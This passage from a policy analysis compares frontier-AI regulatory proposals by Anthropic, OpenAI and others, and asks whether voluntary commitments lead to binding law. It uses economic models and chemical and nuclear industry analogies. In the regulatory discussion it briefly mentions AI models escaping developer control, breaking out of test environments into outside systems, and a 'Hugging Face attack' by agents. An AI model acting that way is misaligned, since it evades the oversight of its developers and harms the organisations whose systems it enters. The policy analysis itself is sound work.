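A better test would compare the frameworks of companies above and below California's $500 million threshold, before and after the law. Even a careful comparison might be inconclusive, because so few developers have published frameworks. Lawmakers don't have to wait for the result, because they can remove much of the incentive by setting minimum requirements, as the FRONTIER Act would.

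### Anthropic's proposals, 2024 to June 2026

At first, Anthropic proposed little that it wasn't already doing. In a 2024 letter quoted in a LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's suggested amendments to SB 1047, the company asked California to focus on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". Companies would be responsible for catastrophes they caused, but the state wouldn't decide in advance what precautions they should take.

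In June 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a national transparency standard. It would require developers of the most capable models to publish their testing methods, steps to reduce risk and release criteria, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Amodei noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published such policies. The standard would therefore have required very little change from Anthropic but more from less open rivals. He also opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which would have left regulators with nothing to enforce if Congress failed to act.

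The Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, would require much more. It would apply to any developer that uses more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

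Some of the duties match Anthropic's own practice. It already publishes a safety framework and reports on its models, and the six-month interval proposed for risk reports is the longest its current policy allows. Anthropic would also have to certify each year that it had followed its framework, with penalties for material misrepresentation.

The duty to hire an independent evaluator goes further than Anthropic's policy, which requires an outside review only in limited cases. Within six months of the law's enactment, an evaluator would get access to the company's most capable models and its unredacted risk report. The evaluator would then state in a published review whether it disagrees with the company's conclusions. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the framework suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones.

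Anthropic also wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous model, but it offered several ways to do this without choosing one. An agency could impose penalties or bans itself, or it could be required to ask a court to impose them. Under the framework, Congress should override state law only if the federal regime is at least as strong as the framework's own strongest measures, and only on the subjects Congress has chosen to regulate. Following federal rules wouldn't protect a company from state lawsuits, which is against Anthropic's own interest because early disclosure can become evidence against it.

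### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill by Anthropic, which had been showing it privately to congressional offices. The draft would give the government a power to stop models, but that power would be very hard to use.

According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's draft bill borrows California's thresholds of $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or badly hurt. The government could block a model only if it could foresee harm above one of those levels in the near future from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could ask for a block, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that the draft would prohibit any other federal agency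 or official from suspending a model.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found Anthropic's draft bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, a judge would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. The draft would override state laws on frontier AI, and it was written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

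The draft falls short of the June framework on two of these points. The framework called for published standards for evaluators and suggested licensing them. It also said only a rigorous federal law could justify overriding the states, and a law that lets evaluators vouch for themselves is hard to call rigorous. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

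Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded part of this. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called the clause on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced, he said states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in making sure developers can shut a model down. He defended a high bar for blocking a model as protection against abuse, but agreed that the power would be useless if the bar were too high. He said the company was still working on rules for evaluators and on ways to slow the whole industry when necessary.

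The draft also improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. It would require developers to report when a model breaks out of its test environment and gets into outside systems, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. A court could stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. Bullock, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said other frontier developers hadn't done as much. He added that a person who takes safety seriously might still weaken the emergency powers out of distrust of the officials who would use them.

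Anthropic had good reason for this distrust, because Commerce had suspended its models only four months earlier, in what the Institute for Law & AI called a "de facto licensing regime". Requiring a judge's approval would protect Anthropic and other developers from another sudden order. But Cimino said the bill would leave export controls in place, so Commerce might still be able to send a similar letter.

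Fear of abuse explains the weak blocking power better than it explains the rules on evaluators, since Congress could write minimum standards for evaluators into the law without giving Commerce any discretion. More likely, Anthropic offered what it thought the current Congress might pass, and put its own protection ahead of some of its June principles.

### OpenAI's request to Congress

OpenAI's position has changed more often. It favored licensing in 2023, but by March 2025 it was asking the federal government to preempt state AI laws, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) reported. That August, its letter to Governor Newsom (OpenAI, 2025) compared state AI rules to regulations that might have slowed the Space Race, and it lobbied against SB 53. After SB 53 passed, OpenAI began campaigning for similar laws in many states, which Congress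 could later turn into a national standard, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI wants to rewrite its Washington playbook with reverse federalism strategy*.

In July 2026 the company said in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) that states should leave major national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts. It also wanted CAISI to have a central role in federal testing.

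On September 9, Lehane asked Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned. He wanted common requirements for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting, and shared measures of progress toward self-improving AI. Developers would have to monitor their models for behavior that violates human intent. If a model broke into another organization's systems, the developer would have to notify that organization promptly in writing.

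OpenAI had recently started doing much of this. Lehane said it had expanded monitoring during training and tests and introduced full monitoring of Astra's activity. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists a required alignment evaluation before deployment among OpenAI's requests, but Lehane described that evaluation only as something the company had done for Astra.

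Lehane's list also didn't specify a size threshold, a reporting deadline or an agency that could stop a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar problem in the June blueprint behind the request, which explained how federal law would override state law much more fully than it explained how anyone would measure a model's danger or who would assess it. By September, OpenAI was at least willing to support state laws until Congress acted, and it said that matching state rules shouldn't mean freezing them.

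The table compares the two companies' 2026 proposals. The OpenAI column also includes its July statement.

| Clause | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's draft bill | OpenAI's requests | Situation now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and test results | Yes, plus a risk report every six months | Yes | Yes | Both companies do this |
| Outside evaluation | Yes, with a published review | Yes, by evaluators who certify themselves | Yes, with consistent federal standards | Both allow some, mostly by agreement |
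| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Yes, including break-ins to outside systems | Yes, plus notice to the organizations affected | California and the EU require some |
| Power to block a model | Several options | Court order at Commerce's request | Shared standards for slowing or stopping; no named authority | The EU has this power; the US has used export controls |
| Who is exempt | Developers below the compute threshold, or below both money thresholds | Presumably the same | Start-ups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier | Neither company would be exempt |
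| Limits on states | Narrow, and only after a strong federal law | No state rules on disclosure, evaluation or incident reports for frontier AI | Leave national security risks and technical reviews to federal experts | State laws apply |
| Limits on federal agencies | Optional limits on discretion, with court review | No suspensions by agencies other than Commerce | None specified | Commerce suspended two models in June |

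### Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI

Meta has resisted outside rules more than Anthropic or OpenAI has. It refused the EU's Code and stayed out of the federal model reviews for weeks after its rivals had joined. Google and Microsoft accepted both. xAI accepted the reviews but only part of the Code, and it sued over Colorado's AI law. These choices show which obligations the companies would accept, but not which federal bill each would support.

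Meta put $65 million into politics and later took back $25 million, according to a report by the journalist Teddy Schleifer that Mowshowitz quoted. Mowshowitz describes it as money against regulation and sees the withdrawal as a sign that the politics had shifted toward safety. But Meta may have had other reasons, and the remaining $40 million is still a large sum.

In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has personally helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation. His donations make it harder to judge how much OpenAI's leaders want the rules that Lehane requested.

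Anthropic and OpenAI also disagreed over a Massachusetts bill. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic praised the Senate's version, while OpenAI objected to its AI provisions and suggested a requirement like Illinois's. In September, Lehane said OpenAI supported independent audits in Massachusetts. OpenAI's two positions are compatible, since Illinois also requires an audit, but its general support for regulation didn't extend to every strict bill.

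### Do safety rules build a moat?

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anticompetitive "moat" protecting large companies from new competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). When Anthropic published its June framework, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance.

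The accusation has some logic, because a rule that requires lawyers, evaluators and security staff costs a giant company a much smaller share of its revenue than it costs a small one. But the thresholds in these proposals exempt small companies. A start-up with $50 million in AI revenue and $200 million in research spending would have no duties under Anthropic's framework, even if it used more than 10^25 operations to train a model. OpenAI also wants to exempt start-ups, though it hasn't said where the threshold should be.

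The companies just above the threshold support Ferguson's argument better. If complying costs $20 million a year, that is 3.3% of revenue for Larkfield, which takes in $600 million, but only 0.03% for a rival that takes in $60 billion. Larkfield isn't a small business, but it is the kind of company that might eventually challenge the leaders. Penalties that scale with revenue, which Anthropic proposed, wouldn't reduce this fixed cost. Lighter duties for companies near the threshold would, and the FRONTIER Act partly takes this approach by requiring a licensed verifier only for the largest developers.

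Some rules could also favor companies that keep their models on their own servers. Anthropic's framework would allow an agency, in extreme cases, to restrict access to a model already in use. Anthropic and OpenAI can restrict access to their main products, but a company that has published its model's weights can't take back the copies, so it might have to be much more cautious before a release. OpenAI says a federal law shouldn't become a way to restrict open models, but neither company's proposal explains how to handle the difference between open models and those kept on a company's servers.

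The companies don't seem to have lobbied consistently for rules that would keep out competitors. Axios (2025) described the leading companies as having shifted from asking for regulation to promoting growth. OpenAI was then trying to remove state rules, which would have helped its rivals too. Anthropic's draft bill would let every large developer choose an unlicensed evaluator, while a company that wanted to shut out competitors would more likely ask the government to require an expensive license. The draft looks more like an attempt to limit what the government could do to Anthropic.

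A rule that serves a company's interests can still be a good one. Outside evaluation could catch a dangerous model whether or not Anthropic benefits from requiring it. To check more directly whether a rule shields large companies from competition, legislators can ask who would have to comply, what compliance would cost a company just above the threshold, and whether a cheaper rule would provide the same safety. By that test, the clauses on state laws and on blocking a model deserve more suspicion than the duties to test and disclose, because those clauses mainly protect companies already large enough to be covered.

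## Do voluntary commitments lead to binding law or delay it?

Voluntary commitments seem to have partly led to binding law and partly delayed it. American states turned the leading developers' practice of publishing safety frameworks into a legal duty, but left out most duties that would have taken decisions away from the companies. It's much harder to say whether the states would have passed stricter laws, or no laws at all, if the companies had promised nothing.

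### Two accounts

Optimists see voluntary commitments as trial runs for laws. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay from the Paris summit of February 2025, Wildeford gives the example of aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations and American regulators later built formal rules on them. He describes a similar path for AI. Companies write their own policies, agree on broad goals with governments and work out how to meet them, and legislators can then make the successful practices compulsory. Legislators find it hard to write good rules for poorly studied dangers, so it helps to know that a practice is workable before the law imposes fines for skipping it.

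In the pessimistic view, a commitment makes a law look unnecessary. Politicians can point to the promise and public worry fades, but the company can still withdraw the promise. Wildeford gives the example of Google, which pledged in 2018, after employees protested, to stop developing AI for weapons or surveillance. It dropped the pledge in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. He also doubts that there is enough time for AI to follow aviation's path, which took decades.

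### What a company will accept to avoid a law

Economists have studied this problem in pollution control since the 1990s. In a working paper, *Voluntary approaches to environmental protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli modeled a regulator who offers a polluter a deal while a legislature might impose a rule instead. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), they asked whether such deals help or harm the environment.

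Suppose Larkfield, the fictional AI developer, sees a 30% chance of a testing law that would cost it $100 million. The law's expected cost to Larkfield is 30% of $100 million, or $30 million. If a voluntary agreement would prevent the law, Larkfield will accept measures costing up to $30 million. If the chance of a law is 70%, that limit rises to $70 million.

The government, likewise, can expect 30% of the law's protection on average if the law has a 30% chance of passing. Voluntary measures may also cost less, because the company chooses how to carry them out. Suppose Larkfield could provide the law's full protection for $80 million using its own methods, with the cost proportional to the protection. It could then provide 30% of the protection for $24 million, or 37.5% for $30 million. Any deal in that range is at least as good for each side as waiting to see whether the law passes. This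 is roughly why Segerson and Miceli found that a mutually beneficial agreement always exists when there is only one company.

But how much the deal protects the public depends on how likely a law is. In this example, the public gets little more than a third of the law's protection when a law is unlikely, and 70% to 87.5% when one is likely. Segerson and Miceli found that a strong enough threat of a law can produce the ideal level of protection, but doesn't guarantee it.

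*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) studies companies that act before anyone offers them a deal. Organizing and campaigning for a law is expensive, so companies can do just enough voluntarily that the law's supporters no longer find a campaign worthwhile.

For example, suppose a testing law would be worth 100 to the public, and a campaign for it would cost 40 and certainly succeed. If the companies do nothing, the public gains 60 by campaigning. If they voluntarily adopt measures worth 65, the law would add only 35, which is less than the campaign would cost, so the public has no reason to campaign. It gets less protection than the law would have given it, but ends up with 65 instead of 60 because it avoids the cost of campaigning.

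Voluntary measures that forestall a law can therefore leave the public better off, provided that people know what the measures are worth and the companies maintain them. If the companies drop some of them after the advocacy groups have moved on, someone has to notice and pay for a new campaign.

Maxwell and colleagues found some support for their theory in data on toxic chemicals. They treated rising membership in conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that companies responded by reducing their toxic releases.

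### When a government rules mandates out

If Larkfield sees no chance of a law, it will accept no measures to avoid one. A government that promises never to legislate gives up its bargaining power, and on this theory it will get only the measures that companies would have taken anyway. President Trump weakened his position this way when he asked companies to police themselves and issued a June order that ruled out using its review program to create licenses.

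Companies must also consider other governments, though. Congress could pass a law under the next president, the states and the EU already have laws, and the Commerce Department showed in June that it could force a model off the market without new legislation. These threats may help explain why six companies signed the Accord with a president who opposes strict regulation. If Larkfield sees no chance of a federal law under Trump but a 40% chance under his successor, it might still accept a voluntary commitment now, though probably one that costs less than 40% of what the law would, because the law's costs are years away.

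A weak voluntary agreement may also be the result of a blocked law rather than the reason it was blocked. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) argued that governments may use voluntary agreements as a weak tool when political opposition makes environmental taxes infeasible. This could describe the White House commitments of 2023, when President Biden faced a divided Congress. If no law could have passed, the commitments didn't delay one, and the public was probably better off with them than with nothing.

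### What the simple theory leaves out

In the example, Larkfield takes the chance of a law as given, but a real company can lobby to reduce it. If Larkfield spends $10 million on lobbying and cuts the chance from 70% to 40%, the law's expected cost falls by $30 million, and Larkfield will then accept only $40 million in voluntary measures.

Glachant (2004) added to the theory both lobbying and the possibility that companies break agreements that aren't legally binding. He found that such agreements never achieve the best outcome for society but sometimes still do better than legislation. That makes sense because companies can also use lobbying to weaken legislation.

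Companies can also free-ride on each other's commitments. If five developers' promises forestall a law, a sixth escapes it without promising anything. Segerson and Miceli found that free-riding makes an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that some companies would still have a reason to take part, because a threat against the whole industry would hurt them too. Frontier AI looks a lot like this, with most leading developers signing most agreements and one or two staying out.

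Keeping a commitment can change what a company wants, and this is the most important omission for the hopeful account. Once Larkfield has paid $30 million for a testing program, a law requiring the same program costs it little more, while a rival without one would still have to pay for it. Larkfield might then campaign for the law it had hoped to avoid. Anthropic's support for SB 53, which it said would formalize what it already did, is consistent with this.

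### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

The best-studied voluntary safety program is probably Responsible Care, which the main American chemical trade association started in 1989. A 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The association required every member to adopt six codes, which contained over 100 management practices.

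Like today's safety frameworks, the codes told companies what procedures to have but not what results to achieve. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it decided by how much. It also graded its own progress. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the program reduced pollution. It used the emissions reports that chemical plants file with the US government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

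Members polluted more than comparable companies when the program began, and in the main analysis they then improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter method, which mostly compared companies before and after they joined or left, found no significant difference. King and Lenox therefore warned against concluding that the program made its members worse, but they found no sign that it had helped. Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members kept improving at about their old rate.

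King and Lenox suggested that membership worked as a "smoke screen". A company with dirty plants could join, look like the cleaner members and come under less pressure to improve.

The program may have done better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in the hospital. Members' plants had more of these accidents, with 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12 at other plants, but more hazardous plants may have been more likely to join. After a statistical correction for this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that the program reduced accidents at members' plants by 69%. The estimate depends heavily on the correction and is statistically significant only by a loose standard, so it is weaker evidence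 than the size of the effect suggests.

Their explanation for the difference between accidents and pollution is still good. An accident exposes a company to lawsuits and higher insurance costs, and managers can prevent some accidents cheaply by being more attentive. Cutting pollution often requires expensive equipment and may bring in no money, especially if the pollution is legal.

AI developers' incentives may be split in a similar way. OpenAI has strong reasons of its own to stop its agents from attacking other companies, since it is defending lawsuits over Hugging Face. It has weaker commercial reasons to pay for protection against the best state hackers, because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people.

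Responsible Care later got stricter. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business article, King wrote that the association responded to his study by adding outside checks and a system for disciplining members. He reported encouraging early signs, such as more members having management systems that reduced toxic waste.

Studies that measured outcomes are less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined emissions at 821 plants before and after outside certification became compulsory in 2005 and found no clear effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

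These results are a reason to expect less from the audits in the Accord and the Illinois law. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its rules perfectly, but if those rules don't require a particular result, the company's performance may stay the same.

These studies measured pollution and accidents, so they can't show whether Responsible Care delayed new environmental laws. They do show that an industry can run a large, respected program for years without clear evidence that it reduces pollution. If a program like that delays or prevents a law, the public gets very little in place of the law.

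### Nuclear operators and the regulator behind them

American nuclear power companies also set up a body to police themselves, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to King and Lenox, Joseph Rees concluded in a detailed 1994 study that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Rees studied a single industry and had no group of non-members for comparison, so his study is weaker evidence about cause and effect than the chemical studies.

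Unlike Responsible Care, INPO had the backing of a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. INPO also had fewer companies to keep track of, and government regulation reduced competition between them, so a careful operator had less reason to fear losing business to a careless one.

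Frontier AI, like nuclear power, involves few companies. But AI developers compete intensely, and no American agency has authority over them as clear as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's authority over reactors. The EU's AI Office comes closer to having that kind of authority.

AI also lacks a good public measure of results. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies because US plants had to report their emissions every year, and they noted that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Nobody can similarly compare developers who sign AI safety commitments with those who don't, because there is no common count of how often models cause harm or nearly do. So even a government that prefers voluntary commitments has a good reason to require incident reports, because without them it can't tell whether the commitments are working.

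### Which company practices became law

CSIS compared nine sets of rules up to June 2026: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for a safety framework, risk assessment, risk reduction and publication of the framework, often in redacted form. Their other requirements vary more. The table combines CSIS's findings with the laws as they stood in early December.

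| Duty | Voluntary version | American state laws | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Leading developers from 2023; Seoul commitments | In all three | In the Code, though the public may get only a summary |
| Assess and reduce severe risks | White House and Seoul commitments | In all three, through the company's own framework | In the AI Act |
| Report serious incidents | A vague White House promise to share information | In all three | In the AI Act |
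| Bring in outsiders | Some outside testing promised at the White House | Removed from the California and New York bills; Illinois will require audits from 2028 | In the Code, with exceptions |
| Don't release a model if its risk is too high | Seoul commitments | Removed from the New York bill | In the Code |
| Be able to shut a model down completely | Not in the joint commitments | Only in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed | Not seriously considered for the AI Act |

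The first two rows fit the hopeful account well. Companies wrote frameworks, the frameworks proved workable, and three states made them compulsory for the largest developers.

The rest of the table fits less neatly with the idea that legislators simply turn existing promises into law. The companies that signed in Seoul promised not to release models with intolerable risks, but New York legislators removed a similar duty from the RAISE Act. Incident reporting did become law, although the companies had promised very little about it.

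How much control the company keeps seems to be a better predictor. A developer that publishes a framework or reports an incident can still decide when to release its next model. It has less freedom if an outsider must evaluate the model first, and less still if the law forbids a risky release. CSIS thinks legislators probably dropped bans on risky release because of industry opposition and concern that the bans were too prescriptive.

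Some evidence supports a milder version of the pessimistic account, in which voluntary commitments limit what goes into a law without stopping it. CSIS describes a possible "lock-in effect" in which New York's law and a Massachusetts bill quickly moved toward California's SB 53 after the final, less controversial version passed. Company practice may have set the content of California's law, which then became the standard for the later ones.

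Voluntary commitments have narrowed the debate only to a limited extent, since Illinois added an annual audit just nine months after Newsom signed SB 53. The Hugging Face attack may then have widened the debate more than three years of commitments had narrowed it. It reopened questions that had seemed settled, including the kill switch, which CSIS had found in June to have lost support but which returned to the debate in both Congress and California.

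### The same few advisers

The laws may also resemble the commitments because the same people helped write both. CSIS calls this "coevolution". Yoshua Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 and then chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice chair for the Code's transparency chapter and coauthored California's report on frontier AI policy. Many of the same advocacy groups took part in Europe and the United States, some with money from the same donors. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI commented in almost every policy process.

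On this view, the companies' frameworks and the laws both grew out of the same circle of experts, and the frameworks didn't lead to the laws. Legislators might have required safety frameworks even if no company had published one. Two facts support this explanation. METR proposed such documents before companies adopted them, and the state laws took their compute threshold from Biden's executive order rather than from a company commitment.

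Shared advisers explain quite well why the same ideas kept appearing in different bills, but not why some were later removed. Bengio favored outside evaluation, for example, but legislators in California and New York took it out of their bills. Experts probably had the most influence while legislators were deciding what to propose, and companies had the most later, when legislators were deciding which provisions to keep.

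### Did the commitments cause the laws?

The strongest evidence that commitments led to law is that California built on what developers were already doing, as both the text of SB 53 and its sponsor's office acknowledged. But California may not have needed the commitments. Its legislature had already passed the much stricter SB 1047 in August 2024, when many of the companies that signed in Seoul had yet to publish a framework.

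The EU passed a law without waiting to see whether voluntary commitments worked. It enacted the AI Act in June 2024, a month after companies made such commitments at the Seoul summit, and used the Code of Practice to fill in the details a year later. Company practice may have affected those details.

Britain is the most likely example of voluntary commitments delaying binding law. The binding rules its government promised in 2024 still haven't appeared, and ministers have reason to fear that a law would end the AI Security Institute's voluntary access to models. But relations with the Trump administration or the dispute over copyright could have delayed the bill even without the commitments.

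The timing of events can't show whether voluntary commitments lead to binding law or delay it. According to the economic theory, anything that makes a law more likely also gives companies a reason to promise more. Suppose an accident raises the chance of a law from 20% to 60%, and companies respond with promises that lower it to 50%. An observer would see laws follow in 50% of cases with promises and 20% of cases without them. Promises would seem to lead to laws, even though they made a law less likely.

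Developers' behavior has roughly followed the threat of regulation. They made their joint promises in 2023 and 2024, while governments were debating new rules. They loosened their promises to pause as Washington turned against regulation, and Anthropic cited that shift as one of its reasons. They then signed the Accord after a summer of break-ins and new bills. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos in April 2026 fits this pattern less well, because a month earlier the White House had asked Congress for a light federal law that would override the states. Anthropic's commercial interest in caution, or a sincere belief that the model was dangerous, could explain that decision better than the threat of a law.

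The nine sets of rules also aren't independent, because their drafters read each other's work, took advice from the same people and sometimes copied the same passages. It would be more accurate to treat them as two or three cases, which is too few to separate the effect of commitments from the effects of elections, accidents and lobbying.

Congress may provide better evidence in 2027. By the end of January, six companies should have hired auditors under the Accord, and members of both parties want to make audits compulsory. If sponsors of a bill persuade doubtful colleagues by pointing to audits that already work, that would support the view that voluntary commitments lead to binding law. If opponents cite the Accord as a reason to vote no, and the bill fails by a few votes, that would be the clearest example so far of a voluntary commitment delaying binding law.
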